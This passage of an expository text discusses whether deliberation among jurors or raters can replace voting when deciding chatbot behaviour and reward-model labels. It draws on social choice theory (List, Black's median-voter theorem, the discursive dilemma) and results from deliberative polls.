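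### One agreed label per comparison

To avoid counting votes, a group has to agree on either the labels or a text that an AI grader can use to produce them.

If 12 jurors discuss each pair of responses until they agree on one label, the labels used to fit the Bradley–Terry model contain no disagreement within the jury. But reaching agreement takes a lot of time. Here is the time needed for 10,000 comparisons, which is fewer than many developers would want.

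| Who judges the 10,000 comparisons | Time per comparison | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 1 minute | about 167 |
| 12 people, each labelling every pair alone | 1 minute each | 2,000 |
| 12 jurors, discussing each pair together | 20 minutes each | 40,000 |

Discussion takes 240 times as many person-hours as a single labeller and 20 times as many as the same 12 people working separately. These figures assume 20-minute discussions, but even five-minute discussions would take 10,000 person-hours in total. AI tools such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements a group could endorse, might shorten the work. But Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation inherently slow. They believe that people who skip the effort of understanding one another lose the change in preferences that makes discussion valuable.

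A single jury would need over 3,300 hours, or about 83 working weeks. A jury that met for 40 hours, the minimum that newDemocracy recommends, could settle 120 comparisons if it spent no time hearing evidence. The developer would then need 84 juries, and they would not all reason alike. One might agree that a chatbot should stay neutral about eating meat, while another might agree that it should give a straight answer about wearing fur. If a reward model were trained on both sets of labels, the fitting procedure would determine the balance between them. Even though neither jury had voted, the developer would still be combining the judgements of people who disagree.

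An agreed label also doesn't record how the jury reached it, so jurors who agreed at once and jurors who changed their minds after 19 minutes would produce identical training data. The method makes more sense for a small set of difficult comparisons, where discussion might be worth the jurors' time, than as a replacement for ordinary labelling.

### One agreed text for a grader to apply

A jury of 12 that spends 40 hours on a list of principles uses 480 person-hours, no matter how many comparisons an AI grader later makes. This is a strong practical reason to discuss principles instead of labels. Discussing principles also fits Habermas's theory better, since his standard applies to norms, and few people would expect every pair of chatbot responses to raise a question of principle.

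Somebody still has to interpret the text that the jurors agree on. Suppose they unanimously adopt the principle that a chatbot should not take sides on contested moral questions, and a grader has to compare two answers about factory farming, one of which calls the practice cruel. The grader must decide whether the cruelty of factory farming is a contested moral question or a fact that most people on either side of the argument about meat would grant. The grader must also decide whether an otherwise neutral answer takes a side if it gives one paragraph to the case for eating meat and three to the case against. The jurors may never have discussed such cases, and could have supported the principle while expecting opposite rulings on them.

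Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difficulty with the word "helpful", which one labeller may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each labeller can apply their own reading consistently, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their concerns about measurement to the principles behind constitutional AI and to language models that act as judges. A vague principle might win unanimous support because everyone reads it differently.

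With a written constitution, the AI grader does most of the interpreting. Its interpretation depends on how its developer trained it and worded its instructions, and the jurors agreed to neither. A jury could narrow the gap between what it meant and how the grader interprets it by attaching worked examples to each principle, much as courts rely on past rulings. Habermas distinguishes discussion that justifies a norm from discussion that applies it, so a group that accepts his standard still has work to do after agreeing on a text.

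The jurors could also check the grader by discussing 100 of the 10,000 comparisons themselves. At 20 minutes per comparison, this would take another 400 person-hours, nearly as many as they spent writing the principles. They could then compare their agreed labels with the grader's and reword any principle it had applied differently. The other 9,900 labels would still depend on how the grader applied the principles.

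## The argument that deliberation must end in a vote

Jurors who discuss how a chatbot should behave may still disagree when their last session ends. Many theorists conclude that discussion can't replace voting, and their argument has four premises:

1. The group needs a decision by some date.
2. Free discussion doesn't reliably bring everyone to agree by then.
3. Some rule has to settle whatever disagreement is left.
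4. Any rule that does this aggregates people's judgements.

If all four are true, a group that deliberates must also be ready to aggregate, which in practice usually means voting.

Supporters of deliberation often grant most of this. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Joshua Cohen (1989) described an ideal in which equals look for reasons that would persuade everyone committed to acting on the outcome. Yet he wrote that "[e]ven under ideal conditions there is no promise" of finding such reasons, and that if they find none, deliberation ends with a vote under some form of majority rule. He argued that deliberation still differs from plain aggregation, because people who have tried to persuade everyone are likely to vote differently from people who haven't. This is a good defence of talking before a vote, but it accepts that a vote may still be necessary.

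Deliberative theorists tend to concede only briefly that deliberation must end in a vote. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, complains that they treat voting as an afterthought and offers a historical explanation. In the 1980s, the political scientist William Riker and his followers used results such as Arrow's theorem to argue that voting outcomes are arbitrary and meaningless. Habermas's major work on communication appeared in English in the same decade. Theorists who wanted to defend democracy therefore looked for its value in discussion.

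### Does the group need a decision?

Developers need a decision partly because they have release dates, but more basically because putting it off keeps the chatbot's current behaviour in place. If 12 jurors haven't settled how a chatbot should discuss eating meat, users will still ask it about meat, and it will respond in whatever way its existing training makes likely, even if that response is a refusal to discuss the subject.

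A jury that only gives advice is under less pressure to vote. Revel and Pénigaud think that AI tools for summarising a group's views should show possible directions, as a compass does, and warn against using the summaries to make binding decisions. A jury could likewise report that nine members favour neutrality and three do not, with the reasons on each side. The jury would avoid a vote, but only by leaving the decision to the company developing the AI, which could weigh the two groups however it liked.

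Deliberation can also continue after the deadline for a decision. Jurors who lose a vote can keep making their case, and the developer can reopen the question before the next release. This fits Habermas's view that people may later find faults in any agreement they have reached.

### How often discussion produces unanimity

In Elster's summary, rational discussion would "tend to" produce unanimous preferences. List calls this the consensus hypothesis and rejects it. If it were true, groups could rely on the pure deliberative model, but very few real organisations manage to decide by consensus alone, the Quakers being the usual example of one that does. Participants in deliberative polls learn a good deal and often change their opinions, but they don't normally end up unanimous. Even after the large shift in the 2011 Korean poll, 22% of participants did not support the view that aid should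 continue regardless of the nuclear issue.

The hypothesis would still hold if deliberation meant discussion that ends in agreement, but List objects that real deliberation would then be rare. A developer also couldn't tell whether a jury had deliberated until it agreed.

List thinks the opposite view, that discussion doesn't change people's opinions, is too pessimistic. He quotes Gerry Mackie's remark that public deliberation on a pending question "seldom seems to change anyone's mind". Mackie thinks this is because each opinion is tied to many others, so the effects of persuasion are often delayed or indirect. If he is right, some of the changes caused by a jury that meets for 40 hours won't appear before it ends. But deliberative polls show that some opinions change within a weekend.

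It also matters what people are supposed to agree on. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002), in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, separate three meanings of consensus:

- **Preference consensus:** everyone wants the same outcome.
- **Informational consensus:** everyone expects the same consequences from each option.
- **Justificatory consensus:** everyone accepts a decision because nobody can offer a sufficient and legitimate argument for an alternative.

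Informational consensus may well leave a group divided. The 100 people could agree that the neutral answer makes readers feel less lectured and still disagree about whether a chatbot should give it. Justificatory consensus could settle a matter without a vote even when opinions differ. For example, every juror in a criminal trial may accept that the admissible evidence is too weak to convict, even if some privately believe the defendant did it. But a court has rules about which evidence counts, while the 100 people would first have to agree on which arguments count. For some of them, the main dispute may be whether appeals to religion or animal suffering should count at all.

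The political theorist David van Mill added in 1996 that a more open discussion may do less to make voting easier. In List's account of the argument, people who may raise any point and defend any position can end up with preferences that still form majority cycles. Organisers could prevent this by restricting what people discuss, but too many restrictions would undermine the freedom and equality that make the outcome legitimate. Van Mill's challenge is to find rules of discussion that avoid both problems. But cycles arise only from certain patterns of disagreement, so a group can avoid them without being unanimous.

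### Consensus as a rule with a default

Some people would say that a group which decides by consensus is using an aggregation rule. The rule is unanimity with a default, meaning the group adopts the proposal if everyone accepts it and otherwise keeps the default. This fits List's broad definition of an aggregation rule.

Suppose a chatbot currently tells users that eating meat is wrong, and the 100 people consider switching to the neutral answer. If 99 accept the change and one refuses, the chatbot keeps its current answer. If it had started out neutral, the same 100 opinions would have kept it neutral. Each person has a veto, but only people who like the default can use it to get what they want.

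Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, in a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions: it accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and responds positively to votes, so that one changed vote breaks a tie. Unanimity with a default treats voters equally but favours one of the options. There can be good reasons to favour one. Criminal courts make acquittal the default because convicting an innocent person is so serious, and a developer might likewise require unanimity before a chatbot may answer a dangerous kind of question. It is harder to justify giving the same protection to a chatbot's current answers about meat.

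Vetoes also become more of an obstacle as a group grows. If each person independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, 12 people would all accept it 89% of the time, 100 people would 37% of the time, and 1,000 people would about once in 23,000 attempts. People who talk to one another don't decide independently, so the real chances might be much better, but a deliberative poll of several hundred people could hardly give each of them a veto.

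If a group comes to agree without taking a vote, the outcome doesn't show whether it used the unanimity rule, because most rules give the same result when everyone agrees. To find out, we would have to ask what the group would have done if one person had held out. If it would have kept the old behaviour, it was using unanimity with a default, and if it would have gone ahead anyway, it was using something closer to majority rule.

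Calling consensus an aggregation rule correctly describes how a group deals with disagreement. Habermas could accept this and still say that it leaves out the important part, which is whether an agreement deserves respect. An aggregation rule treats 100 people who were persuaded exactly like 100 people who gave in because they wanted to go home.

The argument also doesn't show that deliberation must end in a vote. A group with unresolved disagreements could toss a coin or let the facilitator decide. A coin toss doesn't use anyone's judgement. Letting one member decide counts as aggregation on List's definition, which includes dictatorships, but it isn't a vote. The premises therefore establish only that the group needs some way to settle the question. Choosing a vote requires a further argument, and the obvious one is that a vote gives each person's judgement equal weight.

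### Voting on reasons as well as verdicts

Groups that deliberate usually want to give reasons for their decisions, which can make the final vote harder. Suppose three raters use a rubric under which they approve a chatbot's response if it is both accurate and safe, and reject it otherwise.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
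| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every rater correctly applies a rubric that accepts any response that is both accurate and safe, one majority can find a response accurate, another can find it safe, and a third can reject it. If the raters published these results as their collective view, they would contradict their own rubric. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. It came out of studies of courts with several judges, where majorities can accept every condition for holding a defendant liable while another majority finds the defendant not liable.

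If the raters voted only on accuracy and safety and then applied the rubric to the results, they would approve the response. List calls this a premise-based procedure. If they voted only on whether to approve, a conclusion-based procedure, they would reject it. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to train separate models of accuracy and safety and combine their outputs, or to train one reward model on overall verdicts. These three raters' votes would push the first system toward approving the response and the second toward rejecting it.

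The premise-based procedure suits deliberation better, because the group commits itself to reasons and accepts the conclusion they support. But it is still an aggregation rule, and the raters could use it without any discussion. It can also overrule most of the group, as it does here. The result may depend on which questions the organisers treat as premises, and that choice isn't always obvious.

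Discussion could remove the problem. Rater 2 might point out a dangerous instruction that the others missed, and all three would then reject the response as unsafe. Discussion could also leave the table unchanged if the raters have different ideas of what "safe" means.

### What a discussion can do to opinions

List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, proved that settling accuracy, then safety, then the verdict is a surprisingly limited way for raters to work through the rubric. He represented a discussion as a function that takes everyone's opinions beforehand and returns everyone's opinions afterwards, which don't have to agree.

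For people ranking three or more options, such as chatbot responses, the theorem uses five conditions.

1. **Any starting point:** the discussion can begin from any combination of consistent rankings.
2. **Rational results:** everyone finishes with a complete and consistent ranking.
3. **Preserved consensus:** if everyone begins with the same ranking, they all keep it.
4. **Minimal relevance:** nobody's final ranking always ignores the ranking they began with.
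5. **Independence:** a person's final preference between two options depends only on people's initial preferences between those two.

The only function that meets all five is the one under which nobody ever changes their mind.

The proof starts with one juror, whose final ranking depends on the rankings that everyone, including her, initially held. She therefore combines many rankings into one, as a voting rule does. The conditions other than minimal relevance, together with a generalisation of Arrow's theorem, imply that she must always copy one particular person's initial ranking. If that person were someone else, her own initial ranking would never affect her final one, which minimal relevance forbids. She must therefore keep her own initial ranking. The same reasoning applies to every other juror, so nobody's ranking changes.

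With only two options, everyone could adopt the majority's preference and meet all five conditions. This doesn't work with three options, because if the 23 people in the earlier example each adopted the majority's preference on every pair, each person's preferences would form the same cycle as the majority's.

Independence is the condition to give up, because List finds little to recommend the alternatives. Restricting the starting opinions assumes some of the agreement that the discussion was supposed to create. If people may finish with incomplete opinions, the remaining functions let them keep or lose opinions but never gain new ones. Dropping preserved consensus doesn't help much, because closely related versions of the theorem hold without it. Dropping minimal relevance allows people to change their minds, but only by always deferring to a fixed opinion leader.

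Independence is also an odd requirement for a good discussion. Someone comparing the neutral answer about meat with the one that condemns eating it might hear why others like a third answer, which gives an opinion only when the user asks for one. That could reasonably change how they compare the first two. For the three raters, giving up independence means treating the rubric as a whole, so a rater who changes their mind about safety also reconsiders the verdict.

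The drawback is that people may gain by misstating their views. Suppose the raters agree to adopt the majority's opinion on accuracy and on safety, and to derive the verdict from these. All three would then approve the response. Rater 2, who thinks it unsafe, could prevent this by pretending to find it inaccurate. Two of the three would then appear to doubt its accuracy, and everyone would reject it. Voting rules have a similar weakness, and deliberation alone doesn't remove it.

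The theorem doesn't prove that deliberation is impossible, because it assumes that final opinions depend only on initial ones, whereas people in a real discussion also bring facts and arguments. But List warns that adding more inputs doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because a version of the theorem also covers judgements about connected statements, which can include people's reasons.

The theorem is awkward for anyone who requires discussion to end in consensus. A process that takes in many opinions and always returns one shared opinion has the same form as an aggregation rule. If it also meets all the conditions except minimal relevance, everyone must always adopt the same leader's opinion. List finds this ironic, because theorists often offer consensus as a solution to the problems of aggregation.

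### Who sets the options

Voting and consensus both require somebody to state the question first. The Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician after whom the Condorcet winner is named, described how an assembly could do this in a 1793 passage that Austen-Smith and Feddersen quote. The members first debate general principles and then reduce the issue to a few clear questions that each of them can answer yes or no. Condorcet thought it would be virtually impossible to prepare such questions without prior discussion.

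The organisers of a deliberative poll fix the list of options in advance. Revel and Pénigaud observed in 2025 that these polls still aggregate opinions on that list, although the opinions are more reflective. The organisers' choice of options might matter more than how the opinions are counted.

The order of questions can also matter. Suppose a facilitator asks the 23 people to compare two of the three responses, and then to compare the winner with the third.

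| First comparison | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 12–11 | C beats A, 15–8 | C |
| B beats C, 13–10 | A beats B, 12–11 | A |
| C beats A, 15–8 | B beats C, 13–10 | B |

A facilitator who knew these preferences could obtain any result while holding fair votes. Mackie gives a similar example but thinks people exaggerate the danger. He reports that cycles are absent or trivial among the preferences of large electorates, and argues that equal access to the agenda for everyone would remedy the remaining manipulation. His evidence about elections may not carry over to chatbot responses, but a jury could easily guard against the problem by comparing every pair of responses.

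### Ways to avoid the vote

People can support the same principle for different reasons. One juror might want a chatbot to stay neutral about meat because she thinks the moral question is open. Another might think that eating meat is obviously wrong but that lectures put people off. Both can sign the text, and if everyone does, no vote is needed. List points out that such agreements can be fragile, because people who discover they hold a belief for incompatible reasons may each decide to give it up. More discussion could therefore undo the agreement. The second juror might also want to drop neutrality if a gentler form of persuasion worked.

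Someone also has to write a text that both of them can sign, and the drafter's choices may go unnoticed. When software does the drafting, it may also count votes. According to Revel and Pénigaud, recent systems use language models to write several candidate statements from people's free-form opinions and to predict how each person would rate each one. The system then uses the predicted ratings to choose a statement. Participants read a single statement that seems to express their common view, but an aggregation rule has selected it. They can still reject it, but the system has decided which possible agreement they consider.

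The two sides might compromise on a chatbot that gives the main arguments about meat and offers its own view only when a user asks. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* treats negotiation as an alternative to majority rule for dealing with conflicts that discussion has clarified, so a compromise that everyone accepts avoids a vote. But its terms still depend on the default. If the chatbot will stay neutral unless the jurors agree on something else, supporters of neutrality can hold out for better terms, as their opponents could if the default were reversed. Whoever chose the default, probably the developer, has influenced the bargain before it begins. A facilitator who proposes the "middle" position also has some influence.

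A jury can drop disputed items and publish only what everyone accepts. This would leave the three raters with nothing to publish, since they disagree about accuracy, safety and the verdict. The developer could remove the response from the training data, but the reward model would still score any similar response the chatbot later produced. That score would come from labels on other responses, so the raters would only have passed the decision to whoever supplied those labels.

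A group that keeps items with strong but not unanimous support can also accept two findings and still reject the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose ten raters approve a response only if it is both accurate and safe, and they use the 80% threshold that newDemocracy recommends for a jury's final decision. Six find the response both accurate and safe, two find it only accurate, and two find it only safe. Both findings pass with eight votes each, but approval fails with six. List notes that, in general, only a requirement of unanimity is sure to prevent such gaps, and that this requirement leaves the most questions unanswered.

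*Leaving the matter to each user.* The developer could let users choose between a neutral chatbot and one that gives opinions. The 60 people who prefer neutrality and the 40 who want a straight answer could all have what they want, without a rule for combining their judgements about meat. Of the four options, this one most clearly avoids aggregation. It suits questions where one person's setting has little effect on anyone else. It doesn't work for deciding whether a chatbot should help someone write threatening messages, because the recipient has an interest in the answer but doesn't control the settings.

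Even where personal settings work, they remove one collective decision but make the agenda more important. Somebody still has to decide which questions users may settle for themselves, which options appear on the menu, and what the chatbot does for people who never open it. The 100 people might disagree about each of these. For example, a vegetarian who thinks meat-eating is a serious wrong could object that it isn't a matter for personal settings.

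### What a coming vote does to the discussion

Voting can also help people deliberate. When each juror has one vote, a speaker has a reason to address everybody whose support they might need, including people they would otherwise ignore. Having to vote on a definite question focuses the discussion. If jurors know that the minority's votes will go on record, they may feel less pressure to pretend to agree, a pressure that was one of Elster's worries about unanimity. But a speaker who already has seven of the 12 votes has little strategic reason to persuade the other five.

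Requiring unanimity can make people less honest, even though speakers would then have to win over the last doubter. List illustrates this with a jury of three in which a conviction needs all three votes. Each juror has seen one piece of evidence, which points towards guilt or innocence. Two are cautious and would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt, while the third would convict if even one did. They know each other's standards, and each describes their evidence before voting. The third juror's description makes a difference only when both of the others have evidence of guilt. In that case he wants a conviction whatever his own evidence is, so he will report evidence of guilt even if he saw evidence of innocence.

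Austen-Smith and Feddersen compared majority rule with unanimity in a mathematical model of a three-person committee choosing between two options. Each member has a personal interest in one option and also cares about which is fairer. Members don't know each other's interests, and each may have some unreliable evidence about fairness. They all send one message at the same time and then vote. On balance, members share more information and make fewer mistakes under majority rule than under unanimity.

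Members of this imaginary committee can't question one another, and they can lie without being caught. List mentions later work suggesting that unanimity may encourage honesty when people can report evidence that others can verify. A jury discussing whether a chatbot's answer is accurate could often check a member's claims against a reliable source. It would find it much harder to check a juror's claim that the answer had offended people she knew.

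Discussion can in turn fix a fault in voting. Suppose 12 jurors vote without talking, and a conviction requires all 12 votes. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, each juror has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and all want to convict only if they are more than 99% sure of guilt. A juror's vote matters only if the other 11 vote to convict. If those 11 are following their evidence, the chance that they would all vote to convict an innocent defendant is less than two in a million. Even a juror whose own evidence points to innocence should therefore vote to convict. But if every juror reasons this way, their votes no longer reflect their evidence, and an innocent person may go to prison. If the jurors share their evidence first, they have no reason to lie, because they all have the same standard of proof, and they will all vote the same way.

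## The case for discussing first and voting afterwards

Jurors who share their evidence and then vote use the mixed model. Its defenders think discussion can make people's disagreement orderly enough for a majority vote to give a stable answer, even when people remain divided.

Miller (1992) made an early version of the argument in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, claiming that arbitrary voting rules and strategic voting do less damage when citizens discuss policy before deciding. Discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, which reduces these problems, and a group that talks may also be able to choose a voting rule that suits the issue. Dryzek and List (2003) made a more general argument in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*. They used results such as Arrow's theorem to identify the conditions under which a vote is meaningful, and argued that discussion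 can promote those conditions, so the theorems give democracies a reason to deliberate.

Jack Knight and James Johnson also suggested in 1994 that discussion could give preferences this shape. As List notes, they distinguished instability from ambiguity, and the distinction helps to show how much this would achieve. A collective choice is unstable if majorities form a cycle, so that some majority would always prefer to replace the winner. It is ambiguous if different reasonable rules pick different winners. The 23 people's rankings of responses A, B and C led to both problems.

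### Preferences that fit on one line

Suppose the three responses are about eating meat. In A, the chatbot sets out the arguments and takes no side. In B, it says eating meat is wrong. In C, it sets out the arguments and gives an opinion only if the user asks. We can place the responses on a line in the order A, C, B, according to how readily the chatbot offers an opinion.

A person's preferences are single-peaked on this line if they have a favourite response and like the others less the further those are from it on either side. Someone whose favourite is A must therefore rank C above B, while someone whose favourite is C can rank A and B in either order. With three options, the condition only rules out ranking the middle one last.

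Any one person's ranking fits some line, because we could list the options in that person's order. The condition is informative only when one line has to fit a whole group. The line A–C–B fits 19 of the 23 people. The other four rank A first, B second and C last, perhaps because they think a chatbot with an opinion should either keep it private or state it openly.

Now suppose the 23 people talk. The four come to see the choice as being about how readily a chatbot should offer opinions, and decide that C is closer than B to what they want. They now rank A first, C second and B last, and nobody else changes their mind.

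| Comparison | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins, 12–11 | A wins, 12–11 |
| B and C | B wins, 13–10 | C wins, 14–9 |
| A and C | C wins, 15–8 | C wins, 15–8 |

The cycle is gone, and C is now a Condorcet winner. A facilitator could previously get any result by choosing the order of the votes, but now C wins in every order. Two of the four changing their rankings would have been enough, since C would then have beaten B by 12 to 11.

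### Why the middle person's favourite wins

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences. When the 23 people are arranged along the line by their favourite response, eight are at A, six at C and nine at B, so the twelfth person, who has 11 people on either side, is at C. The 15 people whose favourite is C or B prefer C to A, and the 14 whose favourite is A or C prefer C to B.

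The same reasoning works for any number of options. The middle person and everyone to their right prefer the middle person's favourite to any option further left, because it is closer to what they want. Together they are a majority. Likewise, the middle person and everyone to their left are a majority who prefer it to any option further right, so the middle person's favourite beats every other option. This is the median-voter theorem.

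When preferences are single-peaked, people also have no reason to misreport them. If the group asks each person for their favourite option and adopts the middle one, a supporter of B can change the result only by claiming to prefer A, which could move it further from B. The median of three people's ratings was safe from exaggeration for a similar reason.

### What the discussion leaves undecided

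The four people who changed their rankings still like A best, so first choices are split as before, and several voting rules still give different results.

| Rule | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | B | B |
| Instant runoff | A | A |
| Ranked pairs | B | C |
| Borda count | C (one point ahead of B) | C (29 points, to 20 each for A and B) |

The discussion removed the instability but not the ambiguity, because the winner still depends on the voting rule. A defender of the mixed model could reply that once a Condorcet winner exists, the group should use a rule that selects it. That is a sensible reason to choose ranked pairs over instant runoff, but the group still has to choose a rule, and the nine people who want B may prefer to count first choices. Miller would suggest discussing which rule suits the issue. If the 23 people could not agree on a rule, they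 would need another rule to settle it.

A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks C first both before and after the discussion, but C's lead is much larger afterwards. Before the discussion, C scores only about 0.06 more than B. Afterwards, A and B have equal Borda scores and so receive equal rewards. C wins 29 of its 46 comparisons, which puts its fitted score log(29/17), or about 0.53, above theirs. If a chatbot initially gives the three responses equally often and further training strongly favours high scores (β = 10), it would give C 62% of the time using the scores from before the discussion and 99% of the time using those from afterwards, although only six people like C best.

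In this example the reward model ranks the majority's choice, C, first, but single-peaked preferences don't guarantee that result. Suppose 12 people rank A first, C second and B last, while 11 rank C first, B second and A last. All 23 rankings are single-peaked on the line A–C–B, and A beats both other responses by 12 to 11. But C gets 34 Borda points to A's 24, so the Bradley–Terry fit would rank C first. A developer who wanted the majority's choice would need a different rule even after a perfectly successful discussion.

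### How a group might come to share a line

In *Two concepts of agreement* (List, 2002), List separates agreement on the answer from agreement on what the question is about, which he calls agreement at a meta-level. People have this meta-agreement if they understand an issue in terms of the same dimension, even if they want opposite things. He breaks the claim that discussion produces single-peaked preferences into three steps:

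1. People identify one dimension on which the issue turns.
2. They agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each person finds a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it.

A group choosing how to generate electricity might notice that cheaper sources tend to pollute more. The group would then have identified a dimension, the trade-off between cost and the environment. Members would learn that natural gas falls between coal and wind in both cost and pollution. Someone who cares most about the environment would rank wind first, gas second and coal last, while someone worried about bills would rank them in the opposite order.

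According to List, finding the dimension is a normative question, placing the options along it is often a factual one, and ranking them accordingly is a matter of rationality. Information can help people place the options, but it may not settle whether cost and pollution matter most. List therefore thinks finding the dimension is the hardest step, and quotes the economist Dennis Mueller, who found it implausible that an issue would have only one dimension.

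List cites work by William Gehrlein showing that bringing people closer to agreement on the answer, without making their rankings identical, protects against cycles less well than one might hope. Other studies suggest that majorities are likely to be consistent if 75% of people, or even fewer, fit one line. Cycles are still possible, though, and the 23 people had one even though 83% of them fitted the line A–C–B.

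### What happened in nine deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues ran the first empirical test of this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used nine deliberative polls, each with 132 to 343 participants, who ranked three to five options before and after discussion. The polls covered 13 issues. Six polls for Texas electricity companies asked how to meet demand for power, and three of these also asked about broader goals such as low cost and environmental quality. A poll in New Haven, Connecticut, covered the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The other two polls asked about the British monarchy and Australia's head of state.

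For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted:

S = m/n

Here n is the number of participants and m is the number whose rankings are single-peaked on the best line. For the 23 people, S rises from 19/23, or 0.83, before the discussion to 1 after it.

S is above zero even when people's rankings have no pattern. There are k! ways to rank k options without ties, and 2^(k−1) of them fit any given line. A ranking that fits must put one of the line's two end options last, then one of the two ends of what remains second to last, and so on until one option is left. This gives two choices at every stage but the final one. Some line will therefore fit at least 2^(k−1)/k! of people's rankings, which is two thirds for three options, a third for four and about 13% for five.

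Across the 13 issues, the average S rose from 0.51 to 0.61. The increase came almost entirely from issues that had received less public attention.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | S before | S after | Change in S, better informed | Change in S, less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, tax sharing) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate (electricity goals) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
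| High (airport, British monarchy, Australian head of state) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The last two columns cover only ten issues, because three polls had too few factual questions. For these, the researchers split participants into two groups, as equal in size as possible, by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose more in the better-informed group on every issue. This fits the idea that learning brings people's rankings into line, but people who finish a weekend knowing more may differ in other ways, such as their interest in politics.

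S has more room to rise on issues with more options, so List and colleagues recalculated each change as a share of the possible range. The pattern stayed the same. They are more cautious about statistical significance because S has no known sampling distribution. On a rough test, the increase was significant for nine of the 13 issues.

The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing in New Haven. The options ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to a state requirement to share, so they were easy to see as points on a line. Participants did not converge on one answer. The number who liked local control best fell from 43 to 23, while voluntary agreements rose from 14 to 51, incentives went from 48 to 44, and a requirement went from 15 to 12. The chance that two people picked at random shared a first choice stayed slightly above 30%. Across all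 13 issues, that chance fell on nine and rose on four.

An experiment within the New Haven poll makes it more likely that the discussion itself caused the rise. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. In each group, most or all of the increase in S on tax sharing came while that group was discussing tax sharing.

Part of the rise in S in some Texas polls may be due to fewer ties after the discussion, since ties can lower S. In one poll on electricity policies, only 149 of the 232 participants had a first choice listed before the discussion, compared with 224 afterwards. Some people may have formed a definite ranking for the first time instead of changing an existing one to fit a shared line. That would still be useful to a developer worried about labels from people with no real opinion. Ties can hardly explain the result on tax sharing, where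 the number with a first choice rose only from 120 to 130.

### How demanding meta-agreement is

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, challenge the claim that agreeing on the dimension is easier than agreeing on the answer. They point out that to agree on a dimension, people must mean the same thing by the word for it and accept the same facts about every option. The 23 people might all say that the issue is how readily the chatbot offers an opinion. But if some expect nearly every user to ask for one, they may see C as almost the same as B.

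Ottonelli and Porello add that the dimension needs two opposed values. If everyone cared only about avoiding lectures, and agreed on which responses contained them, they would all rank A first, C second and B last, and there would be no disagreement to vote on. For people to disagree along one line, some must care about restraint and others about candour, and all must accept that more of one means less of the other. A response that was both restrained and candid would have no clear place on the line.

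People can agree on an answer without any of this, as the two jurors did when they supported neutrality for different reasons. Ottonelli and Porello think insisting on a shared understanding suppresses an important kind of pluralism and makes people see their values as opposed when they are only different. This insistence can also make dissenters look irrational. For example, the four people who rank C last would seem to fail List's third step, but they may be judging the responses by whether the chatbot is open about its views.

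Supporters of the mixed model can reasonably reply that majority voting needs single-peaked preferences, not meta-agreement. List said in 2002 that people's rankings can fit a line even if they think about the issue in different terms, and most of the benefit comes when most people's rankings fit. But meta-agreement was supposed to explain why discussion produces this pattern. Without it, supporters need another explanation, and one possibility is that people copy the rankings of politicians they trust. List and colleagues think their results for better-informed participants count against mere copying. Copying also seems less likely when the question is how a chatbot should discuss meat, because few politicians have publicly ranked the options.

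Other deliberative theorists have a looser aim. In *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, Curato, Dryzek and colleagues recommend a "metaconsensus", in which people recognise one another's values and preferences as legitimate, and they accept that voting or negotiation may follow. A metaconsensus is probably easier to reach and leaves more room for pluralism, but the 23 people could fully respect each other's values and their collective preferences could still form a cycle.

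The choice of line can also decide the winner. If the 23 people had settled on a line with B in the middle, and each had kept their favourite and rearranged the rest to fit, B would have beaten A by 15 to 8 and C by 17 to 6. With A in the middle, A would have won both its comparisons. Whichever response the group places in the middle wins, because no response has a majority of first choices. A facilitator who can no longer control the result through the order of votes might therefore still influence it by suggesting what the disagreement is about.

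Computer simulations by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy lend some support to this worry. They studied anchoring, the tendency of early contributions to pull a discussion in their direction. On average, anchoring affected the outcome more than the speakers' social influence, the popularity of a speaker's opinion or the similarity of the group's members. It also often accompanied a move towards preferences that fit a line. So when rankings come to fit a line after a discussion, it may be because people heard one framing first.

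### Issues with more than one dimension

Ottonelli and Porello report two counterexamples that Jonathan Aldred raised in 2004. People might agree that hair colour is the relevant dimension, but colours have no natural order. Or they might agree on hair length, but some might prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between. Ottonelli and Porello answer that people in the second group are really judging something else, such as how fashionable a haircut looks. This answer keeps the theory intact but requires everyone to judge by the agreed dimension alone, which is a lot to require when an issue has several dimensions.

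List replies to the general worry about several dimensions by arguing that majority preferences can be consistent even if people don't order the options along a common line. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that they are consistent if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. For example, everyone might either love or hate a response that answers the question about meat with a joke, so nobody would rank it second of three. Majority preferences among the three responses could then not form a cycle, whatever dimensions people had in mind. List concedes that it is harder to explain why discussion would produce these weaker patterns.

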